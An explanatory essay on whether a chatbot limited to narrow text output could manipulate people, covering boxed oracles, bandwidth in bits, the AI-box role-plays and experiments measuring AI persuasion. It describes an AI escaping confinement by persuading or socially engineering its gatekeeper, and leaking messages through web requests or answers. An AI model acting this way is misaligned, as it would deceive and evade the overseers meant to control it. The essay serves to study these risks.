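# Can a chatbot with restricted outputs manipulate the world? Persuasion through narrow channels and its limits

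## What does it mean for a chatbot to act through a narrow channel?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations, usually in text, in which people ask it questions or give it tasks. In its plainest form, it can only produce words. It has no body, bank account or control over other machines, so it can change the world only when somebody reads its words and does something because of them.

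Some people who worry about very capable AI have hoped to make a potentially dangerous system safer by letting it act only through a restricted *channel*. A channel is the route by which the system's output reaches people, including any limits its builders place on that output. They might allow only text, only short text, or only a choice from a list of answers. The influence the system could still have depends largely on *persuasion*, which is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Persuasion becomes *manipulation* when it bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses.

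People disagree widely about how much influence can pass through a narrow channel. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, claimed that a "transhuman" mind, one that thinks both faster and better than a human, could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, does not believe such claims. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself", and that words don't work that way. The two also have a bet on a broader question. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront and gets back $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with ours) has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

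Both claims could be true: that no ten words would drive a contented economist to suicide, and that a superhuman talker could persuade someone to let it out of confinement in a long conversation. Caplan limits the machine to ten words, while the role-play Yudkowsky devised to test his claim runs for at least two hours. Caplan also picks an outcome that almost everyone has the strongest reasons to resist, whereas agreeing to release a machine might even seem like a kindness. The important question is how a machine's ability to persuade varies with the length of the message, the person who reads it and what that person would have to do.

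### From output to outcome

We can split the route from a chatbot's output to an event in the world into steps. For example, a chatbot might argue that a town should close its old bridge, and a town councillor might read the argument.

1. The output reaches someone. The councillor may never open the program.
2. The person attends to it. She may skim two lines and close the window.
3. A belief or a motive changes. She may read every word and disagree, or agree that the bridge is unsafe and not much care.
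4. The person acts. She may be quite convinced and still say nothing at the council meeting.
5. The act has an effect. She may propose the closure and lose the vote.

The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances of its five links, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones held. If every link holds half the time, the outcome follows in about 3% of cases (0.5⁵). If the chatbot could change the mind of everyone who pays attention, the third link would rise from 50% to 100%, but the total would rise only to about 6%. Even at 90% per link, the total is 59%. These numbers are invented, and real links are not so separate, since an absorbing message holds attention better and a clever one asks for something the reader is able to do. Still, a chatbot's success at changing opinions bears on only one of the five links, so it is weaker evidence of the chatbot's ability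 to bring about the outcome than it first seems.

Yudkowsky's and Caplan's opposing claims are mainly about whether words can change a person's mind. In Yudkowsky's role-play, one person plays the AI and another plays the *gatekeeper*, whose consent the AI needs to get out. The rules require the gatekeeper to keep talking for the agreed time and forbid listening to classical music instead. They also give the gatekeeper sole power over the release and the social right to decide on it. The rules therefore guarantee reach, attention and effect, so the role-play tests only the change of mind and the decision that follows from it. Yudkowsky notes that a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but he doesn't want to test that. Caplan's example is similar to the role-play. Suicide needs nobody else's cooperation, so once he has read the ten words, the outcome depends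 almost entirely on whether they could give him the motive.

### Persuading, instructing, paying and breaking in

A system with no body can affect the world in ways other than persuading people, and arguments about persuasion go wrong when they mix these in. The word *superpersuasion*, meaning persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans, makes this confusion easy. Someone who pictures a magically good argument will find the idea much stranger than someone who also has bribes, threats and deceit in mind.

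Instructing a willing user is the easiest case to separate from persuasion. Someone who already wants to make a weapon and asks a chatbot how to do it does not need a new motive, so the risk depends on whether knowledge was what he lacked. Caplan doubts that it usually is. When Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, raised the prospect of AI guiding a team of biology students to a deadly virus, Caplan replied that they would still lack the labs and physical materials, just as one person with perfect blueprints could not build a nuclear bomb from what is on sale in his hometown. He was drawing on the economics of production, where most products need several inputs together and more of one seldom makes up for the lack of another. Wiblin answered that good advice reduces the number of people and the level of expertise a project needs, so some groups that could not have managed it before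 now can.

Payment changes people's motives through money rather than words. A system without funds can only promise to pay, and a promise is text, so it counts as persuasion, and also as manipulation if the system could never deliver. Yudkowsky draws the same line. The player in the AI's role may offer the gatekeeper "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain" inside the story, but may not offer a real $100 outside it or hire real thugs. Threats can likewise be divided into those that somebody could carry out and those that are only words.

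A program can break into computers without changing anybody's mind. If it finds a flaw in a server and copies itself there, its success depends on the contest between attack and defence in software, as Caplan says when Wiblin puts such a scenario to him. Some break-ins do involve persuasion. Security specialists use the term *social engineering* for tricking people into giving up access, for example by talking an employee into revealing a password. A restriction on text affects only this manipulation, not the break-in that follows.

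### Boxes, oracles and what they leave out

The idea of restricting an AI's contact with the world grew out of a worry about *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than any human, whose goals might be flawed. One proposed response was to build an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* contrasts oracles with "genies", which carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereign" AIs, which pursue goals of their own. A *boxed AI* is one kept apart from the world except for a limited channel to its human overseers. The paper uses the two terms almost interchangeably, since its oracle sits in a box and communicates only by text messages. It argues that libertarians, communists and Kantians would disagree about what values to give an AI that acts by itself, but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.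 However, the people who read the answers are outside the box, and the paper calls social engineering the oracle's most dangerous tool. It argues that imperfect precautions are still worth having and that overseers can combine several of them. One such precaution, choosing answers only from a list judged safe beforehand, led to the *low-bandwidth oracle*.

Those precautions restrict different things. A limit on *output* restricts what the system can send, including how long its messages may be, how often it may send them and which answers they may contain. A limit on *observation* restricts what the system can take in and keep, such as memory of earlier conversations, internet access or information about what happened after its last answer. A limit on *action* removes every means of affecting the world except communication, so the system has no body, tools or money.

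Limits on a system's output, observation and action can be tight or loose independently of each other. An essay-writing chatbot that remembers its users and searches the web has loose limits on output and observation, even if it can do nothing but write. Letting it make purchases would loosen the limit on action too. An oracle that may only answer yes or no could still have read the whole internet, and would know a great deal about whoever is asking.

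Each limit also disrupts the chain at a different point. A limit on action forces every outcome to pass through a person. People understand this restriction best, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* favours crude versions of it, because an oracle might conceivably hack a sophisticated lock with a blinking light but could not kick down a wall without limbs. Output limits make it harder to change someone's mind, since they leave less room to give reasons, answer doubts or build trust. Limits on observation make it harder to fit the message to the reader and to learn from failure. The paper recommends resetting the system after each run because this prevents some long-term plans. It presents limiting what the system sees as less effective, since every question reveals something. Someone who asks which of two vaccines to give to children first has disclosed that there is a disease,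 two vaccines and probably a shortage of both. A very capable system might infer far more, and its overseers cannot calculate how much.

The limits also aren't always as separate in practice as they seem. Read-only access to the internet can still let a chatbot send information out, because fetching a web page means sending a request to somebody else's computer, and the request can contain a message. Yudkowsky lists read-only internet access among the concessions that a real AI could obviously use to get loose.

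### How narrow is narrow?

The natural unit for measuring a limit on output is the *bit*, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Two bits can distinguish four messages, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ. *Bandwidth* is how much information a channel can carry, measured in bits per message or, more loosely, in words per minute.

The count is simple for a fixed list of answers, but ordinary prose requires an experiment because letters are not equally likely and a reader can often predict the next one. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry about 4.7 bits. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon measured how far English falls short of this. He had a person guess a text one letter at a time, guessing again until they got each letter right. With the previous 100 letters in view, the first guess was right 80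 times out of 100. The list of how many guesses each letter took contains the same information as the text, since an identical guesser could use it to reconstruct the text. The list is mostly ones, so it compresses well. Shannon concluded that English carries on the order of one bit per letter when the reader has that much context.

English words average 4.5 letters by his count. With a space and some punctuation, six characters a word is a fair round figure, and so is six bits. This gives a rough scale:

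| Output | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One answer from a list of 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Ten words | about 60 | about 10¹⁸ |
| A 55-word message | about 330 | about 10⁹⁹ |
| A 294-word message | about 1,760 | about 10⁵³⁰ |

The figures in the lower three rows are rough estimates. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character and puts the true value at 1.1 or less, so ten words might carry anywhere from 36 to 78 bits. These are averages for typical prose. Ten unrelated words, chosen at random according to how common each is, would carry nearly 120 bits on Shannon's figures, but they would hardly make a sentence. The scale still holds because its steps are much larger than the uncertainty. It also quantifies the gap between the two opening claims. Someone who types 40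 words a minute for half of a two-hour conversation produces 2,400 words, or about 14,400 bits, while Caplan allows only 60 bits.

But bits measure how many messages the system could have sent, not how much effect the one it sent will have. A 294-word description of a sunset uses about 1,760 bits and will probably change nothing. A surgeon who asks whether a tumour is malignant, and plans to operate if it is, can remove a patient's lung because of a one-bit answer. That answer has a large effect because the surgeon framed the question, has an operating theatre, and decided in advance what she would do if the answer was yes. An equally short answer to a question nobody planned to act on would have no effect.

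A small number of bits limits how finely the output can steer. With a single yes or no, the system can only choose between two courses that the asker has already laid out. It cannot propose another, give a reason or answer an objection. Ten words are enough to name a person or place the reader had not thought of, and 55 are enough for a short argument. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" (about 1.6 bits an answer) would need considerably longer to mount a successful social engineering attack, but could still push human development in particular directions through its answers. Ten yes-or-no replies together carry as many bits as one choice from the list of 1,024, and each reply is another opportunity to pass a hidden message. An oracle allowed to state a probability to three significant figures conveys about 10 bits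 in a single answer. This makes each answer riskier, but the paper points out that overseers would then have fewer follow-up questions to ask.

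## What are the arguments in principle, and what did the AI-box role-plays show?

An oracle that can only say yes or no cannot use rhetoric. Most of the argument about AI persuasion concerns whether a determined person could resist a far more intelligent partner over a wider channel, an ordinary text conversation.

### The case that intelligence would get through

Yudkowsky sets out the argument as a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealing an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other replies that the quality of the seal doesn't matter, because "Humans are not secure." When the first speaker protests that he can always say no, the second answers that the AI would make him want to let it out. The argument depends on this step, because being able to refuse protects a person only while he wants to refuse, and a conversation can change the beliefs and feelings behind that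 wish.

That makes escape conceivable, but it doesn't show that anyone or anything could find the right words. To argue that something could, people who believe in superpersuasion usually point to human examples. Charles Manson's followers committed murder for him, and the founders of religions changed what millions of people lived for. Manson also used drugs and power games, so he is a poor model for a text-only system. Scriptures and manifestos are better models because they have moved readers who never met the author.

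Caplan gives a milder example. He told 80,000 Hours that his Twitter polls suggest hundreds of children exist because of his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids*, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the true number were over 1,000. Twitter polls are weak evidence, but having a child is among the biggest decisions most people make. His interviewer, whose wife was pregnant, put the chance that the book had tipped his own decision at 10% or 20%, and said it had been a close call anyway. Words can sway people who are already close to a decision, and a book with many readers will reach a lot of them. In the same interview, Caplan says it is hard for a psychologically normal person to follow a very biased news source for long without absorbing its views, even knowing about the bias. So his doubt about ten words doesn't commit him to thinking that people could resist months of talk.

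The last part of the case is that a system could combine the skills of many persuaders. No human persuader works on everybody, but perhaps most people would fall for at least one, and a system that had learned from every great persuader could use whichever approach suited each person. How much this adds depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 5% of the public. A system with all their skills could win over half the public if each persuades different people, but only 5% if they all persuade the same people. The system would also have to work out which approach suits whom, which is harder if it can't observe much. Some skills may not transfer either, since the effect of a threat from a large man or a plea from a child depends partly on who is speaking.

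### The case against, and the replies

A chess engine that beats every human would probably still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. Intelligence helps the engine find the best available move, but even that move will be bad if all the others are too. An AI with only 500 words to talk someone into a terrible act may be in the same position.

This analogy shows that a large enough handicap can cancel any advantage in intelligence, but not that a limit of 500 words is large enough. A persuader also has opportunities that a chess player never has. Chess players want opposite things, while a chatbot and its reader often want some of the same things, and people build an oracle because they want its answers.

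Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a conference talk by Maciej Ceglowski, makes a related argument about a cat. Stephen Hawking, the severely disabled physicist, wants his cat to get into its carrier. He could model the cat's behaviour or spend his career studying feline motivation, but he can't talk the cat into the carrier if it doesn't want to go. Ceglowski expects the objection that Hawking is an unfair choice, and answers that an AI on a server would have no body and would likewise have to talk to people to get what it wanted. In a second version the owner is Einstein, who can grab the cat, but that uses force rather than intelligence, and the cat could resist fairly well.

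The cat example is a good counterargument to the claim that intelligence automatically gives control over less intelligent creatures. It is a worse guide to persuasion, because a cat understands almost nothing its owner says. People take advice, believe promises and act on descriptions of things they have never seen, so a clever talker has much more to work with. Ceglowski adds that if the gap in intelligence were big enough, the AI might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. This seems less likely for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing, although knowing about people in general is different from knowing how to persuade a particular person.

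Ceglowski also admits to being "an incredibly persuadable person". He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night, and would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. His remedy, which he calls the outside view, is to judge an argument by its source and setting. If strangers in funny robes give you an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, you notice the robes and don't join their group. A gatekeeper could judge every plea for release this way, without having to win the argument. But an oracle would be useless if its overseers dismissed everything surprising it told them, and a harmful answer might not look like a plea.

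Another argument against is that much apparent persuasion is really exchange. A car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, an employer can offer money and status, and a stranger in a bar can offer company. If that is most of what makes people say yes, a brilliant talker with nothing to give might do worse than a mediocre salesman. The reply is that a chatbot can offer good answers. People who have had a year of sound medical or business advice from a system have a reason to trust its next answer, and they may not want to lose access to it. Limiting the system's actions doesn't reduce this influence, but restricting it to a short list of permitted answers removes much of it.

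Famous leaders also depended on circumstances. Rasputin had a hold over Russia's imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and people he had not won over murdered him. Dictators had street posters and Steve Jobs had his keynotes, but a boxed AI has no such way to reach a mass audience. One reply is that a capable system could wait for its moment, as Lenin did through years of failure, or back many human proxies and drop the ones who got nowhere. Such a plan needs time and many listeners, so it might work for a chatbot with a large public but works much less well for a system that talks to a few overseers and loses its memory after each session.

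People can also walk away from a chatbot. A man sends his mother flowers partly because she would be sad the next time he saw her if he didn't, but he can ignore a chatbot's request, close the laptop and hear no more about it. Somebody has to read an oracle's answers, however, and that person can't stay away permanently.

The argument from evolution is that human minds evolved among people trying to persuade them, so we have long practice at both persuading and resisting. We have no comparable history with higher mathematics, so machines might surpass us there much earlier. This is a reason to expect superhuman persuasion to come late, but it doesn't limit how persuasive machines could eventually become. Our defences also developed around faces, voices and reputations, most of which are missing from text. Measurements of current systems' persuasiveness are better evidence about the timing.

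### Five levels of persuasive power

People disagree about this partly because they have different amounts of persuasive power in mind. A scale posted on an internet forum has five levels, with the fourth split in two.

| Level | What the system could do | Observed or conjectured? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman | Observed in chatbots |
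| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a friend who really wants something | Observed in people |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Give people entirely new goals, as the most persuasive people in history did | Observed in a few people, some of the time |
| 4a. Super-personalised or super-numerous leader | Do the same to a great many people, fitting the message to each and steering them all towards one end | Conjectured |
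| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Conjectured |
| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Make people do anything their bodies are capable of | Conjectured |

The scale's creator thinks that chatbots have already passed the first level, and would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible. The nearest human precedent for 4b is ordinary hypnosis, which needs a suggestible, willing subject and by most accounts can't make people harm themselves or others. Level 5 has no human precedent. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to insert light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shine light on it directly. People who take level 5 seriously also mention adversarial examples, inputs built to make a neural network produce a chosen output. Those are easiest to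 construct with a full description of the network's internal connections, which nobody has for a human brain.

Level 4a differs from level 3 mainly in how many people the system talks to. A system with one overseer can't reach level 4a, however clever it is, so restricting access would prevent the most powerful level that this author finds plausible. Yudkowsky's talk of taking over a human mind sounds more like 4b or 5. Getting out of a box takes less than that, since only one person has to decide to let the system out, and a level 3 persuader might convince some gatekeepers.

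### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky devised his role-play for people who said they could not imagine being persuaded. The first two games, in 2002, had no agreed rules except secrecy and a two-hour minimum, and he wrote fuller rules afterwards. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the person playing the AI pays a small agreed sum. The release has to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. The AI player may lie, and also decides how any test inside the story turns out. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer and the AI player supplies one, the gatekeeper can't then declare that it killed the patients. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, may drop out of character, and makes the final decision in disputes about the rules.

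Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that sceptics who read a log would say they wouldn't have fallen for it. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, he argues, they can't convince themselves that it wouldn't happen to them.

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell with $10 at stake and David McFadzean with $20. He later played three more for higher stakes, won the first, lost the other two and stopped. The gatekeeper who released him in the first higher-stakes game said he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. The gatekeeper doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason outside the game to win.

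In 2013 a player with the pseudonym Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI, then reported two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The first was as gatekeeper and the second as the AI, so only the second ended with the AI's release. Tuxedage also tightened the rules, because Yudkowsky's allowed a gatekeeper to type "k" after every message without reading it, or to browse Facebook. By the end of that year Tuxedage claimed three wins and three losses, apparently counting only games played as the AI.

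Those logs all stayed secret. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) is the first detailed public record of a release. The gatekeeper, a regular partner in online role-playing, had put his chance of losing at 0%. He hadn't checked the clock, and he released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the agreed limit. Yudkowsky's rules let a game run over if the gatekeeper keeps talking. The gatekeeper's computer had restarted during the session, and the two players rebuilt the missing part of the log from memory. A third person reviewed the game and accepted it as a win. Her one reservation was that the players had agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI, which may have made the gatekeeper more willing to trust the AI.

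*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024) describes a more recent game, which lasted about four hours. Datawitch, who played the Gatekeeper against a housemate called Ra, had also thought losing was impossible. They sat in separate rooms and communicated only by text. They put up no money, didn't announce the game publicly in advance, and kept the log secret because it contained things Datawitch would not want online.

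### What the games are evidence of

Gatekeepers released the AI in eight of these 14 games, but that is not an estimate of how often gatekeepers give in overall, because people write up surprising results more readily than dull ones. Several commenters on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* mentioned winning as gatekeepers, and one suspected that such wins usually go unreported. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that there had been a great many games and that AI wins were "definitely the exception rather than the norm". If 100 gatekeeper wins went unreported, the release rate across all games would be 7%, not 57%.

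A small sample matters less if the question is whether a release can happen at all. Yudkowsky was answering people who said nothing could persuade them once they had made up their minds, and one real counterexample refutes the general form of that claim. But when the log is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a counterexample is real, because they can't rule out a bribe or a gatekeeper who gave in to draw attention to the dangers of AI. One commenter on Datawitch's account proposed that a trusted third party read the log and report only whether anything of that kind had happened. Tuxedage's 2013 win had a similar check, in which a reader of the log confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

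The players were also unusual. Yudkowsky accepted only opponents who favoured boxing and could not imagine losing, so their defeats are less likely to have been staged but are weak evidence about other people. In the two defeats described most fully, those of Datawitch and pinkgothic's opponent, the gatekeeper knew the winner well. Tuxedage advises against playing friends, partly because they know more about the gatekeeper and get more sympathy. A real system might know its overseer as well as a housemate does, but only if its builders had given it access to that much personal information.

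The game also lacked real stakes, and Datawitch knew that giving in would not unleash anything on the world. One commenter on the same write-up offered to play gatekeeper at odds of 10 to 1, putting up at least $10,000 against $1,000. Anyone with more than about a 9% chance of winning should have accepted, but he predicted that nobody would. Datawitch answered the general criticism that the game handicaps the AI as well, because its player has only human abilities and a few hours, whereas a real gatekeeper would have to hold out indefinitely as a full-time job. That is a fair reply, but there is no way to tell how far the two distortions cancel out.

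The rules also remove some ordinary precautions. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may declare that the week has passed. The gatekeeper can't consult a real friend or run a real test. In the game Tuxedage won as the AI, the gatekeeper said afterwards that after a fair bit of thought he no longer stood by his decision, and he described the experience as a phase that had lasted quite a while. A real week's delay might therefore have prevented the release. The games are therefore most informative about a lone overseer who can act at once.

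Prisons provide a much larger sample, with real stakes. Another of Datawitch's commenters said that prisoners and guards play this game a million times a day, and the prisoners almost always lose. A hospital worker replied that escapes do happen, citing two patients who had got away from their escorts and the murderer Danelo Cavalcante, who got out of a Pennsylvania jail. But the hospital worker didn't say that any of them had talked a guard into letting them go. The comparison is good evidence that trained staff, working together under rules and facing punishment for a mistake, can withstand persuaders of human ability. It doesn't show whether they could withstand a superhuman one. An oracle's overseers also couldn't ignore most of what it tells them, as guards can with prisoners, because they are there to listen.

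None of this tests a narrow channel, since the rules give the AI's player at least two hours of conversation. Yudkowsky once described a harder version in which the gatekeeper can end the game at any moment by declaring the AI destroyed, and has promised friends to do so immediately, but the AI's player gets one line in first. He thought he had a decent chance of winning if the stakes were large enough to make him play again. One line in the chat system he had in mind holds about 560 characters, or very roughly 560 bits, compared with 14,400 bits for a two-hour typed conversation. No single character would persuade anyone of much, so there must be some length below which extra intelligence stops helping. Yudkowsky had not played this version when he proposed it, so his estimate was a guess about where that length lies.

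## How far does text conversation change minds, and what happens when messages are shortened and slowed?

An experiment on political opinions has since measured how much less persuasive a chatbot is when it has to write shorter messages more slowly. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) first compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders, then limited the AI to human message length and typing speed. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

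### Ten policies and a 100-point scale

The people to be persuaded signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for online research. They rated how far they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, and the researchers averaged three answers into a score from 0 to 100. A web application then paired each of them at random with an AI or a human, without revealing which. They exchanged messages for between two and ten turns, then rated the position again. The median conversation took six turns and 14 minutes.

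People's answers can change when they are asked the same question twice, even if nobody argues with them in between. To allow for this, some participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject instead. This group is called an *active control* because its members also had a conversation. A persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' final scores, adjusted for their starting scores. If both groups start at 40, and one ends at 55 after an argument while the other ends at 42 after a chat about gardening, the effect is 13 percentage points (pp), meaning 13 points on the 100-point scale.

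The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade mainly by giving information, which had worked best in an earlier experiment. To find the best lay persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To help the debaters, the researchers let them choose the ten positions by vote, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For Study 3, they hired 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

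| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 percentage points (pp). It led on each of the ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp, so one badly chosen topic doesn't explain the result.

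A few debaters could still be much better than the average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies, and the highest was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI in those studies. These estimates were adjusted towards the group's average, because a couple of dozen conversations give a noisy measure of anyone's ability. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everybody had been exactly as good as the AI.

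The results are also evidence against the view that humans would persuade better with warmth than with facts. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points.

We can't tell from a 13-point average shift how many people changed sides. Everyone might have moved 13 points, or a quarter of them might have moved 52 while the rest didn't move. A gatekeeper either releases an AI or doesn't, and we can't estimate the chance of release from an average shift on a scale.

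### The throttled AI

Study 2 tried to close the gap by training the humans and restricting the AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

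Coaching made their messages 19% longer but improved their effect by only 1.0 pp, too little to distinguish from no improvement. Compared with the AI conversations in its own study, the group had trailed by 6.0 pp before coaching and trailed by 4.1 pp afterwards. (The 4.6 pp in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average over all three studies.)

In these conversations, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and began to answer in less than a second, while the debaters in Study 1 wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To see how much this advantage in length and speed mattered, the researchers added a throttled AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages as short as a debater's.

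The waiting was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers corrected the average rather than each message. They set the next day's target at (E − pM)/(1 − p), where E is the desired average, p is the share of planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average so far. This is the length the remaining messages need to bring the overall average back to E. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations and the goal was 51, the new target would be (51 − 24)/0.6, or 45 words. The throttled AI ended up averaging 55 words and 92 seconds per message, though individual messages could be longer.

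The throttled AI no longer had a measurable lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from −1.7 to +1.6. Its effect was 4.2 percentage points smaller than the unthrottled AI's.

But the throttled AI was still persuasive. Its effect was nearly 10 pp (13.9 minus 4.2), about twice that of the random laypeople. It kept roughly 70% of the effect with less than a fifth of the words. If persuasion had been proportional to length, 55 words would have produced an effect of only about 2.6 pp.

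At the same message length and speed, the AI in the experiment was no more persuasive than a well-prepared champion debater, so its lead seems to have come from how much it could send and how fast. But the debaters changed minds with messages of that size, and so did the AI when it was restricted to match them. Limiting the chatbot to 55 words would have reduced it from more persuasive than the best humans tested to about as persuasive as them, which would not have made it harmless.

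The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from this test which mattered more. Long messages might persuade even when sent slowly, or quick replies might persuade by giving people less time to think of objections. The channel was also still fairly wide. Six replies of 55 words come to 330 words, or about 2,000 bits on the scale used earlier, with a chance to answer objections after each one. A chatbot that can only choose among listed answers has a much narrower channel, and we don't know how persuasion changes between the two.

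There is one measurement of persuasion by a much shorter message. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology students 30 reasoning questions with two possible answers each. In their third experiment, with 420 students, an AI argued against the correct answer each student had given with the most confidence (95% on average). A text conversation of up to five minutes persuaded 42% of the students who had one. Of those who saw only a line stating that the wrong answer was correct, with no reasons, 17% switched.

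With two possible answers, that line carried one bit. In an earlier experiment, the team assumed that the probability of a person switching by chance is half their doubt, or 2.5% for someone who is 95% sure. So a bare assertion from a machine had some influence, although much less than a conversation. The students knew the hint came from an AI assistant and were solving puzzles that many people get wrong, so they had some reason to defer to it. A similar line about immigration policy, or about whether to let an AI out of its box, might have no effect.

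Tests between language models, the programs behind current chatbots, show a similar pattern. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) limited the length of the messages one model wrote to persuade another and found that longer messages were usually more persuasive, especially on questions with objective answers. This is weak evidence about people, who can get bored and stop reading.

### Thirty-seven claims or twelve

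Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's extra words helped because they contained more claims. They used an automated system to find every checkable claim and check it with a web search. The unthrottled AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the throttled AI made about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the average persuasive effect. The fit is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

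The participants' own ratings fit this explanation. Throttling seems to have reduced how informative people found the AI more than how much they liked it. People who talked to the throttled AI rated both the strength of its arguments and the amount they had learned from it 11.8 points lower than people who talked to the unthrottled one. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them were also lower, but by little more than half as much, and they found the throttled AI more human.

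None of this proves that the claims caused the persuasion. Nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant, and groups with more claims also tended to have more words, faster replies and a machine as the persuader. In a model that included both claims and words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but that is still a correlation. Interested people may also ask more questions and so draw more claims from their partner, in which case the number of claims would partly result from their openness. And an 89% fit between 13 averages is weak evidence about any single person, since averaging hides most of the differences between people.

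Coaching the debaters provides a small test of the explanation. After coaching, they made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation. The AI was 4.2 pp more persuasive when it made 37 claims instead of 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, 54% more claims should add about 1.6 pp. The debaters' measured gain was 1.0 pp, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which is consistent with both that prediction and no gain.

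The same figures suggest that the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the throttled AI, which made 12. Something other than the number of claims must have helped them, perhaps that they were better at choosing which ones to make.

Even if the claims did persuade people, Hackenburg and colleagues can't say how. They mention three possibilities, with different implications for a narrow channel. Each claim might persuade a little, and then a shorter message would always be weaker. People might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments say, and a short message would lose that effect too. Or more claims might raise the chance of including the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. A word limit would then be a much poorer defence against a system that could identify that argument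 in advance and send it alone.

A word limit could also become less effective as models improve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, on some of the same issues but with a newer model. Its chatbot made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The newer model is the most obvious reason, but the comparison was not controlled and the messages may have differed in length.

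A rival explanation is that chatbots persuade by sounding certain. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared AI and human persuaders in a quiz. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. But when the team analysed why Claude did better, words of complete certainty such as "absolutely" and "definitely" explained part of its lead more reliably than length did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, wrote 51 words per question and had no significant overall lead over the humans, so extra length evidently isn't enough. (The team compared DeepSeek with the humans from the earlier study, which makes that result less secure.)

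In the policy conversations, however, the AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Certainty may matter more in a quiz than in an argument about policy, because people taking a quiz want the right answer and have little else to go on.

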